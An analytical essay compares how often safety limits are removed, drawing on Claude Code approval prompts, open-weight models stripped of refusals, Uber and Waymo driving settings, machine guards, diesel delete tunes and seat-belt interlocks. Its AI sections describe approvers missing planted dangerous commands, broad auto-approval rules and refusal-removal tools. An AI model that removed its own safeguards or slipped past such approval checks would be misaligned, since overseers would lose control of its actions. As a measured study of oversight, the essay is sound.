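Users switch approval prompts off more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while people with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time.

Anthropic attributes the rise to steadily building trust, but some of it may come from which users stay long enough to be counted. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users might have been more willing than others to skip approval from the start. New users have also had less time to find the setting.

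| What Anthropic counted | Share | Out of | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 97% | Permission requests shown | Leaves out commands that users approved in advance |
| Sessions started with checks off | 25% | Interactive sessions | Frequent users count more |
| Sessions with no manual approval | 20%, rising to over 40% | Sessions of users at each level of experience | Long-standing users are unusually keen |
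| Actions with no sign of human involvement | At least 27% | 998,481 actions by agents built on Anthropic's models | Long tasks count more, and an AI model judged each action |

The last row covers outside developers, who build their own agents on Anthropic's models. They don't start with Claude Code's prompts, so if a check is missing, they usually left it out rather than turned it off. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, where approving every step takes longest.

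By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves commands in advance. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad, but its wording doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. The share of active users whose rules let nearly any command run could therefore be about half, which would be almost everyone who wrote a rule, or only about a quarter.

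People switch safeguards off mostly for convenience. Skipping approval prompts saves a user time and mainly puts their own work at risk. An engineer interviewed in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* did not want to "sit there and click approve all the time", but his company considered skipping the checks too dangerous to allow. He now lets the classifier check all the code he writes, and goes back to approving actions himself when the work affects other teams.

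Knowing the risks does not seem to stop people from switching safeguards off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had approved every command beginning with "python", which allows almost any program to run. One user had pre-approved a command that starts another copy of Codex with its checks off.

Both companies published these figures while promoting automatic reviewers as the remedy, so they had a reason to make manual approval look bad. But the figures come from records of what users did, which are more reliable than what users say about how careful they are.

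### When approval becomes automatic

A high approval rate does not prove that users have stopped reading the requests. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, a second AI agent, examines every request and still approved 713 of the 720 in the sample, or 99%.

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is much better evidence. With the prompts on, testers who had already answered 50 or more requests let through about 95% of the dangerous commands. All of the commands would have gone through with the prompts off. At that stage, the prompts provided about a twentieth of the protection they could have, while users still had nearly all the inconvenience.

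When a user stops paying attention to the prompts, no setting changes, so an administrator who checked the configuration would conclude that the limit was in force. The user may later decide, reasonably, that the prompts are a waste of time and turn them off.

People read some of what agents show them. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. They probably reject most of these plans for reasons unrelated to danger. But plans come up less often than commands and directly affect whether users get what they want, so users have a reason to read them.

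Experienced users may also be replacing approval with active monitoring. Anthropic found that they interrupt Claude Code in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with about 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets the difference as a sign of such monitoring and argues that rules requiring approval of every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

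That is plausible for ordinary mistakes, which a programmer can see and undo. It is less reassuring when a command deletes something permanently, because the user has to interrupt it before it finishes. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The typical turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest run for more than 45 minutes, and few people watch a screen for that long.

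Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among flagged sessions where users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those where a classifier did the checking. The rates among all sessions are presumably much lower. Users also chose their own mode, and may have chosen differently for risky work. The comparison doesn't include people who skipped checks altogether, so it can't show how much harm skipping them causes.

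### Counting models that no longer refuse

People who remove refusals from an open-weight model often publish the altered model. Most of the altered models that researchers have counted are on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

Three research teams have tried to count AI models whose safeguards have been removed. For *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues started from about 1,200 known examples and traced which other models were related to them. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Sokhansanj searched model names and descriptions for words such as "uncensored". For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs also searched by keyword, then used an AI model to sort the results. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report on Michigan Public, gives a simpler count of models that carry one popular label for models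 that don't refuse requests.

| Source | Counted up to | Number | Main problem with the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | March 2025 | 11,598 | Includes models that never had refusals |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | "Roleplay" was one of the search terms |
| 10a Labs | Early March 2026 | 12,360 | Two-thirds are compressed copies |
| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Covers only one label |

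The number of distinct altered models is much smaller than these totals suggest. 10a Labs counted 3,471 originals, which other people had repackaged an average of 2.4 times each, mostly to run on ordinary computers. An AI model did the sorting and no person checked it, so even this figure is approximate.

Altered models are a small share of all models. Sokhansanj counted 8,608, about 0.4% of the more than two million models on Hugging Face at the time. The share among language models must be higher, because the two million include image and speech models, which Sokhansanj did not count. Lin and colleagues' count is 1.7% of the 700,000 models they say the site held. That share is probably too high, because the 700,000 figure dates from June 2024 and their count of altered models extends nine months past that.

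A model labeled as having its safeguards removed may still refuse some unsafe requests. Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models on 50 unsafe requests, and they complied with 80% on average, compared with 19% for five unaltered models.

### How fast the numbers grow and how often people download them

The number of new models with their refusals removed has grown rapidly. Lin and colleagues found 42 in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. 10a Labs, counting only originals, found about 89 a month until late 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, when a new tool had automated the work. Hugging Face also grew quickly, so the share of models with their refusals removed may not have risen.

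More altered models don't automatically lead to more use. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend such models. About 30 new applications appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth began to speed up in mid-2025, before the automated tool existed and at about the time altered models became easier to install.

Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of altered models, though about a tenth of the models had no download data. One ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counts over 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 prominent open language models from November 2023 to March 2026. Sokhansanj's figure is about 1.4% of that. The comparison is rough, because the larger total covers six more months but leaves out many less popular models.

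Lin and colleagues' averages imply a much higher total, about 179 million downloads. But ten models account for nearly half of these, and the most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, was released without built-in refusals, so people who download it have not removed any safeguards.

Downloads are also a poor measure of use. A company may download a new copy of a model every time it starts a server, while someone with an altered model on a laptop may use it for a year after downloading it once. Hugging Face's figures also exclude downloads from other sources. Of the applications 10a Labs found, 43% mention Ollama, a program with its own library of models, and only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Altered models could therefore account for much more than 1.4% of use, but nobody has measured their share.

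### Why people want models without refusals

The people who publish these models often state what they are for. Lin and colleagues sorted the descriptions, and many models had more than one purpose:

| Stated purpose | Models | Share of 11,598 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted answers in general | 5,056 | 44% |
| Adult role-play | 3,446 | 30% |
| Sexual content | 2,411 | 21% |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 | 20% |
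| Unrestricted coding | 807 | 7% |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 | 4% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 | 3% |

Lin and colleagues call all of these functions malicious, which is too broad, since wanting a frank answer about anatomy is not malicious. But publishers' descriptions probably understate misuse, because fraudsters have no reason to disclose their plans.

Applications give a somewhat better idea of what people do with the models. 10a Labs classified 25% of the 1,643 applications as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware, and the other 75% as ambiguous. General chatbots made up 37% of the total, and cybersecurity tools and document processing made up 16% each. The malicious share of use could be well above or below 25%, because the count covers only public projects, many of which may have no users, and criminals have good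 reason to keep their code private.

Some people switch safeguards off for research, though no count separates them from people with other motives. People interviewed by Michigan Public said that security staff use unrestricted models to study attacks and that police could use them to simulate terrorist plots. Others object to the safeguards on principle. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing refusals, does not want a few companies to decide what is acceptable. The same report gives examples of misuse. In one, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. Such examples show that misuse happens, but they do not measure how common it is.

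Some companies now sell models with safeguards removed. On 31 August 2026, Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards. The Chinese company Z.ai had released the original earlier that month. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that Abliteration advertises its version for offensive cybersecurity and for testing AI agents, work that other models refuse. Abliteration has replaced Z.ai's limits with far looser ones, but its models still won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm.

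Wright thinks the company is targeting developers annoyed by overcautious models, especially Anthropic's, but calls removing safeguards a reckless response. If Wright is correct about the customers, strict filters on Fable 5 helped create demand for a product without them.

### Where the maker still has control

Customers can try to get around Fable 5's filters but cannot turn them off, because the filters run on Anthropic's servers.

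Anthropic has less control over Claude Code's permission prompts, because it deliberately lets users skip them. Still, when it made the classifier the default in August, new sessions switched to it unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. In that mode, Claude Code also suspends users' broadest rules for approving commands until they change mode, because those rules would let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier. Anthropic could therefore reverse many removals at once, but only for people who accepted the new default.

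Z.ai has no comparable power over downloaded copies of GLM-5.3. It could train its next model to refuse more firmly, and researchers are trying to make downloaded models harder to alter.

A website that hosts altered models could slow their distribution by removing a few accounts, since three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted. One of the three, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says that copies of those models still circulate. Lin and colleagues had already found a third of the models they studied on five other platforms. Hugging Face had marked only 16.5% of the models in their study as unsuitable for some audiences, and that label doesn't prevent downloads.

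The maker's control also affects what anyone can know about removal. Anthropic can report how many sessions skip approval because it runs the service behind them. Nobody receives such reports from a model on a private laptop, so researchers count published files instead. Comparing the 25% of sessions with the 0.4% of models therefore can't show which limit people remove more often.

How much a low removal rate matters depends on the kind of harm. If unrestricted chatbots encourage vulnerable people to hurt themselves, the damage grows with the number of users, so a small share of use means less harm. But an attacker who wants help breaking into a hospital's computers needs only one altered model that is good enough, though most are probably too weak. In 10a Labs' count, 41% had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which makes them small enough to run on a laptop and far weaker than the best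 models. As makers release stronger open-weight models, the altered versions also become stronger, even if their share of the total stays the same.

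## Cautious driving settings in driverless cars

Unlike the maker of a downloadable model, a company that runs driverless taxis controls every copy of its software, so it can make a whole fleet more or less cautious within days. The results appear in crash reports and in videos recorded by other people. Driverless cars are therefore the clearest case of AI developers adjusting a conservative setting in a physical system after releasing it.

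### When to brake for a doubtful signal

A car's sensors often detect something that could be a person or nothing. Braking hard every time makes the ride uncomfortable, blocks traffic and risks a collision from behind, but a car that ignores doubtful signals will sooner or later hit someone.

Suppose that hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as a needless hard stop, and that braking always prevents the collision. The car should then brake whenever the chance that the signal is a person exceeds about 0.1%. This threshold is adjustable, like *λ* in an impact penalty. The company hears every complaint about needless stops, but most of the harm from a collision falls on the pedestrian. If the company bears all the harm from needless stops and only 7% of the harm from a collision, it serves its own interests best by having the car brake only when the chance exceeds 1.4%.

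The company can also make the car wait briefly for better evidence. At 45 mph, the car travels 66 feet each second it waits.

Uber had reason to worry about sudden stops when it was testing self-driving cars. In the 18 months before March 2018, its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of these, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car, though some of those drivers may have been careless. The figures come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash that followed.

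### The braking that Uber held back

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Two systems in the car could have braked hard for her.

One of them was Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists and avoid or soften a collision at speeds of up to 43 mph. It was active when a person drove, but switched off whenever Uber's software took control. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misread the other's signals, and because the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

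The other system was Uber's own software, which had a built-in delay. If preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), or a very sudden increase in braking, the software held off braking for one second. During that time it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the human operator could take over, though the software did not alert the operator. Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.

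After the delay, the car braked hard only if it could still prevent the collision within Uber's limits. If it could not, it sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

### Less than six seconds in Tempe

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
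| 5.2 | 44.6 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | About 45 | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, but not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | She is partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Steering round her is no longer possible, and the one-second delay begins |
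| 0.2 | 40.5 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded its record of her movements, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber also had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to expect this.

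Removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented the collision. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the full force Uber allowed, but it had only 1.2 seconds before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would have hit her at 30–35 mph instead of 39.

Volvo's system would probably have done much better. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy, and the same model of car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly.

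With both systems held back, safety depended on the operator, who was looking down towards a phone streaming a television show. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber, which had cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier and rarely reviewed video from the camera facing the driver. The NTSB points out that people are very poor at watching for rare failures in a machine that usually works. Claude Code's testers similarly approved dangerous commands after dozens of harmless ones.

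### How Uber restored the braking

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. It resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then, Uber and Volvo had solved both technical problems with keeping the factory braking on. Uber had moved its radars to another frequency, and the companies had worked out which system's braking commands should take priority.

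Uber also shortened the one-second delay in stages, testing as it went, and then removed it. It let braking build up four times as fast, and had the car brake hard even when that could only make a collision less severe. Uber reported no increase in needless hard braking. The false alarms that had justified the delay were therefore not a serious problem at 25 mph, though they might have been at 45 mph.

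Uber also changed the software to keep its record of an object's movements after reclassifying it, and to allow for people crossing the road anywhere. It put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds. In Uber's own simulation, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car from hitting her.

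### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo runs driverless taxis, so an overcautious car can get stuck with nobody at the wheel. One San Francisco resident spent several minutes in a Waymo behind a double-parked car while someone unloaded furniture, according to a newspaper report excerpted by Human Progress. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, describe a worse case from December 2025, when a power failure knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights and Waymo's cars stopped and blocked other traffic.

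During 2025, Waymo made its cars drive less timidly. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, said in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive" and needed to do so to expand in San Francisco's busy streets. He also said that cars become disruptive when they are too passive.

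One pedestrian said he noticed a Waymo begin to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of it. WRVO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) describes abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns. The resident who had been stuck, however, now happily takes Waymos downtown.

This loosening helped other drivers as well as Waymo, because a taxi that doesn't block the road is better for both. But an outsider can't work out from the phrase "confidently assertive" how much room the car leaves for a pedestrian, or how certain the software must be that the way is clear.

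### Stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped until it has finished loading or unloading. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, opened an investigation in October. In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars, which meant updating it without taking the cars off the road.

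Waymo explained the fault in its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes wrongly judged that a waiting car was blocking a bus, and drove the car past the bus to clear the road.

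Waymo did not mention assertive driving in its explanation. Both changes affected how readily a car moves off, but that similarity is not evidence that one caused the other. The fault does show that a developer can loosen a limit by accident. Waymo had not decided to be less careful around school buses, but changing one part of its software altered what another part did.

Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The company linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault.

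*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, had recorded 23 violations by late January, some of them after the recall. The causes varied. On 12 January, a Waymo stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles illegally passed the same bus.

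Austin's school district asked Waymo to suspend its service while children were travelling to and from school, a simple capability limit that would have lost Waymo some fares every school day. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo refused. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, and mentioned that the district had recorded more than 10,000 violations a year by humans. Those totals can't show which drivers are safer, because humans also encounter far more school buses.

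In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further investigation into whether the update had worked, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The update may still have helped, because cars with the original fault were on the road for only about two months, whereas a year has passed since then. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time.

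### Waymo's crash figures

Waymo compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The figures below come from a Waymo update, from Waymo (2026) and from Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

| Driving up to | Driverless miles | Crashes with serious injuries | Crashes with any injury |
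|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170 million | 92% fewer | 82% fewer |
| March 2026 | 220 million | 94% fewer | 82% fewer |
| June 2026 | 271 million | 95% fewer | 82% fewer |

These totals include years of driving from before the cars became more assertive, but subtracting the first row from the last gives the figures for the first half of 2026. If the human crash rate stayed the same, Waymo had 80–84% fewer injury crashes over those 101 million miles than human drivers would have had. If the cars' settings had been loosened dangerously across the whole fleet, the reduction would probably have been smaller.

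The serious-injury figures are less certain because such crashes are rare. Waymo's safety dashboard shows 47 fewer of them up to March than human drivers would have had, which implies about three crashes instead of 50. Each additional crash would lower the 94% reduction by two percentage points.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also favours Waymo. Over about 50 million driverless miles, it found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police than with human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. NHTSA notes that Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025, so most of the miles in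 the study probably predate the assertive style. This makes the study better evidence for the safety of the earlier, more cautious cars than for that of the assertive ones.

Infobae also reports the objection that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so comparing Waymo with it may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. This objection doesn't affect the comparison of Waymo's recent record with its earlier one. That comparison is evidence that a developer can make a cautious system somewhat bolder without causing more injuries, but it can't show that each change was safe. The crash figures also exclude the school-bus violations, because none led to a collision.

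### Telling a tested adjustment from an unsafe removal

Uber and Waymo both wanted fewer needless stops. They differed mainly in how likely each was to discover a mistake before it killed someone.

| Change | Measurement | Remaining backup | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber holds back hard braking | Inadequate risk assessment, according to the NTSB | One operator, whom Uber rarely checked | Arizona did not review test plans |
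| Uber removes the delay after the crash | Tests at each stage | Volvo's braking and two operators | The NTSB's investigation |
| Waymo's August 2025 software | Monitoring on the road found the fault after release | Collision avoidance stayed on | School districts, NHTSA and later the NTSB |

Developers have to measure the harm from a change as well as the convenience. Uber could easily have counted how many needless stops its delay prevented, but the danger appeared only when a person was in the way and the operator was not watching. Measuring before and after a change also lets developers reverse it quickly, as Waymo tried to do in November.

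A backup limits the damage from problems the tests miss. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a parked car in Santa Monica, California. Waymo says the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before it hit her. Her injuries were minor. Uber's 2018 software would not have braked hard for a collision it could not prevent.

The NTSB can only make recommendations, as Lung and Carlson note, but NHTSA can act on safety defects. Outside investigators are most useful when they have their own evidence. Austin's bus cameras recorded violations whether or not Waymo reported them. Without those cameras, the public might have learned of the update in November 2025 but not of the violations that followed it.

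## Removal rates for machine guards, exhaust controls and seat-belt interlocks

Waymo can change the software in its whole fleet, but users control the safety limits on most older machines. Researchers have estimated how often people removed three such limits. The best-known estimates are about 37% for guards on factory machines, 15% for pollution controls on diesel pickup trucks, and 33% for a device in 1974 cars that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. These figures measure different things over different periods, and the 37% figure is an average of opinions.

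### Guards on German factory machines

A typical machine guard is a door around the moving parts, with a switch that stops the machine when someone opens the door. An operator can defeat the guard by removing the switch's small key from the door and leaving it in the switch. The machine then runs with the door open.

Germany's workplace accident insurers suspected that machine guards and other protective devices were commonly defeated, but their accident statistics did not record it. Inspecting all of the roughly 133,000 metalworking companies they insured would have cost too much. In *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) instead asked 940 people who knew such companies to estimate the share of these devices that had been defeated. About two-thirds of the respondents were inspectors or safety specialists, and the rest were company staff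 and managers attending training courses.

On average, the study's respondents estimated that operators had permanently defeated 14.1% of protective devices and temporarily defeated another 22.7%. Together these make the often-quoted figure of nearly 37%. KAN's *Machine safety* (2012) presents this as the share the study had shown to be defeated, although nobody had counted any devices. In the appendix tables published by DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation, the estimates for temporary defeats have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, almost as large as their average. Company safety specialists put the total at about 32%, and inspectors put it at about 38%.

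The insurers repeated the survey between 2020 and 2022 with 839 people from many industries. DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* reports an average estimate of 27.2%, but this is a share of machines, while the earlier figure was a share of devices. A machine counts even if operators have defeated only one of its guards, so we can't tell from the two surveys how much tampering has fallen. Tampering has probably fallen somewhat, since 57% of the later respondents thought it was less common than ten years before and only 19% thought it was more common.

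Better figures may not exist. IFA, the insurers' research institute, describes the 2006 report as still the only systematic study of the subject.

### Why operators defeated the guards

The 2006 study also examined 202 machines on which someone had already defeated a guard. These cases can't give a removal rate, but they show why people defeated the guards. Operators complained mainly that the guard blocked their view of the work, and many also found that it slowed them down or interrupted the process. 83% thought that defeating the guard benefited the company.

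In roughly 30–40% of the cases where someone had defeated a guard for automatic running or for setting up the machine, there was no safe way to do that task. When people had defeated a guard for a particular task, they left it defeated afterwards for automatic running 69% of the time.

Removal was also easy. It took about 12 minutes on average, and in three-quarters of cases nobody had to make or buy a tool. Operators could quickly undo more than 90% of the changes, for example before an inspection. In 19 cases the manufacturer's service staff had shown operators how to defeat the guard, and ten machines had arrived with the means to do it.

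On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), inspectors and safety specialists rated the added danger at 4.2 on average, while operators rated it at 2.5. Apfeld and colleagues attribute the gap to experience, because someone who has often worked without a guard and never been hurt comes to think that doing so is harmless. But the machines' records showed 27 accidents and 13 near misses, though not all of these happened because of the defeated guard. The operators' average may also understate how much danger they felt, since inspectors completed some of the questionnaires without anyone from the company, and more operators said they felt unsafe when company staff took part.

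Managers often knew about the tampering, and companies tolerated it in nearly 60% of the 2006 cases. In the later survey, respondents estimated that guards had been defeated on 33% of machines at companies where a manager had tolerated it at least once, and on 23% at companies where none had. Reported accidents from tampering were about twice as common at the tolerant companies (37% against 18%). Respondents with a low opinion of a company might have given worse answers to all of these questions, so the true differences could be smaller.

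Manufacturers and employers in Germany now have a duty to prevent tampering and to reduce the incentive for it. In *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, Hofmann (2022) attributes most tampering to protective devices that make the machine harder to set up, repair or clean. The later survey supports this. In it, 45% of respondents said that people often or constantly defeat movable guards such as doors, but only 15% said so of devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when something crosses a beam and don't block the view.

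### Pickup trucks without exhaust controls

Modern diesel trucks have filters and catalysts that remove soot and nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. Some owners remove this equipment to avoid maintenance costs, and others do so for more power or better fuel economy. The owner or a repair shop takes out the hardware and installs software called a delete tune, which lets the engine run without the hardware and keeps the warning light off.

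*Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), a report by the US Environmental Protection Agency, estimates how many large pickups had all their exhaust controls removed between 2009 and 2019. Investigators collected sales records for delete tunes and counted one truck per tune sold, because sellers usually unlock a tune for only one vehicle. When they had records from only some of a product's distributors, they assumed those records covered 25%, 50% or 75% of its sales and scaled the count up accordingly.

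| | Trucks | Share of the 3.8 million diesels from 2003 or later | Share of all 5.8 million diesels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed sales | 352,109 | 9% | 6% |
| Confirmed and estimated sales | 557,478 | 15% | 10% |

The widely quoted figures of 550,000 trucks and 15% are therefore accurate, but more than a third of those trucks were extrapolated. EPA also warns that it was adding up what its investigations had found, not estimating how common tampering is nationally. The investigators had no sales data for 12 of the 57 product lines they knew of, and they left out trucks whose owners had changed the software but kept the hardware. Both omissions make the count too low. But they also compared sales up to 2019 with trucks registered in 2016, which leaves newer trucks out of the total and makes the percentage somewhat too high.

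About half of the trucks were three years old or less when their exhaust controls were removed, so tampering was not mainly a way to keep old trucks running. Many of the mechanics the government later convicted said they were helping people who couldn't afford repairs. That may be true of some customers, but it is unlikely to explain most sales for nearly new trucks.

Without its controls, a truck emitted 30 to 300 times the nitrogen oxides in tests, and 15 to 40 times the soot and other particles. EPA expected the 557,478 trucks with controls removed, 15% of the total, to emit an extra 570,000 tons of nitrogen oxides over their lifetimes. It would take more than 9 million trucks with working controls to emit that much. That is about two and a half times the number of trucks of this kind in the country, with or without controls.

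Each removal also did more damage as the controls improved, because a more effective limit prevents more harm while it is in place. Trucks from 2003 to 2006, which had fairly simple controls, each added about 0.2 tons of nitrogen oxides after tampering. The newest group, with the most effective controls, added about 1.6 tons each.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Federal law prohibits tampering with exhaust controls and selling devices that defeat them, but enforcers had too few resources to stop either. The Day's *550,000 pickups are cheating on diesel emissions* reports that many retailers advertised the devices openly online and often avoided penalties. The EPA made the devices an enforcement priority from 2020 to 2023 and focused on sellers because there were far fewer of them than truck owners. It completed 189 cases, only 17 of them criminal, with over $61 million in penalties, according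 to National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026).

The government then reversed course. In November 2025 President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had served seven months in prison for disabling emissions controls. In January 2026 the Justice Department told prosecutors to drop all pending criminal cases over the sale of devices that disable these controls. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* reports that the order could affect more than a dozen prosecutions and more than 20 investigations. The order relied on a new legal argument, rejected by EPA's career lawyers, that tampering with emissions software is only a civil offence.

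Trump pardoned nine more people in July. One of them, Aaron Rudolf, had been involved in selling or installing over 250,000 devices (Guillén, 2026, *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics*). Another, Jonathan Achtemeier, ran a company that made $5 million in gross profits from this work over about four years. He had received four months in prison and a $25,000 fine, so even before the pardons, the penalties were not always large compared with the profits.

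Sellers can still face civil penalties. Reichley (2026) reports in *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern* that public health advocates are alarmed, while industry representatives say truckers and parts makers needed clearer and more workable rules. EPA's count ends in 2019, so it can't be used to tell whether weaker enforcement has led more owners to remove their controls.

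EPA has also proposed to weaken the limit itself. Many diesel engines need a fluid that helps to break down nitrogen oxides, and they lose power if it runs out, until the driver adds more. Wolfe's *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule* (2026) reports that EPA plans to end this slowdown, which truckers find troublesome. NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties* (2026) calculates that if only 2% of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, total nitrogen oxide emissions from heavy vehicles between 2027 and 2055 could be up to 38% higher. The comments come from environmental groups that oppose the change, and the 2% is an illustration, but the result agrees with EPA's own finding that a few uncontrolled trucks can produce most of the pollution.

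### Cars that would not start

From August 1973, US regulators required every new car to have a seat-belt interlock. The engine would start only if the driver and any front passenger sat down first and then pulled out or fastened their belts. The order mattered because owners of earlier cars had silenced a warning buzzer by keeping the belt permanently fastened behind the seat.

Westefeld and Phillips (1975), in *Safety Belt Interlock System*, measured the effect for the government. Observers in 19 cities recorded whether people in the front seats wore belts, and noted licence plates so that the researchers could check each car's age. The table gives the results for the last two months of 1974.

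| Cars | Lap and shoulder belt | Lap belt only | No belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 models, with an interlock | 41% | 10% | 49% |
| 1973 models, with a light and buzzer | 5% | 23% | 72% |
| 1966–1971 models | 5% | 11% | 84% |

The jump from 5% to 41% overstates the interlock's effect. The 1974 cars also had new belts whose lap and shoulder parts were permanently joined, so anyone who put on one put on both. A fairer measure is the share of people wearing any belt, which rose from 28% to 51%. *Buckling Up* (Transportation Research Board, 2004) describes a separate study by Robertson that found 59% in the 1974 models and 28% in the 1973 models.

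In the new cars, the share of people in the front seats wearing both belts fell from 64% in February 1974 to 41% by November, while use in 1973 models hardly changed. Some interlocks broke down, and drivers who disliked them learned to get round them. In telephone interviews with 2,226 owners and drivers, 33% said someone had defeated the interlock in their car, usually by unplugging the seat sensor. Another 13% said they left it connected but sometimes got round it, for example by buckling the belt behind their backs. These are drivers' own reports, but they fit the observers' finding that about half of the people in these cars wore no belt.

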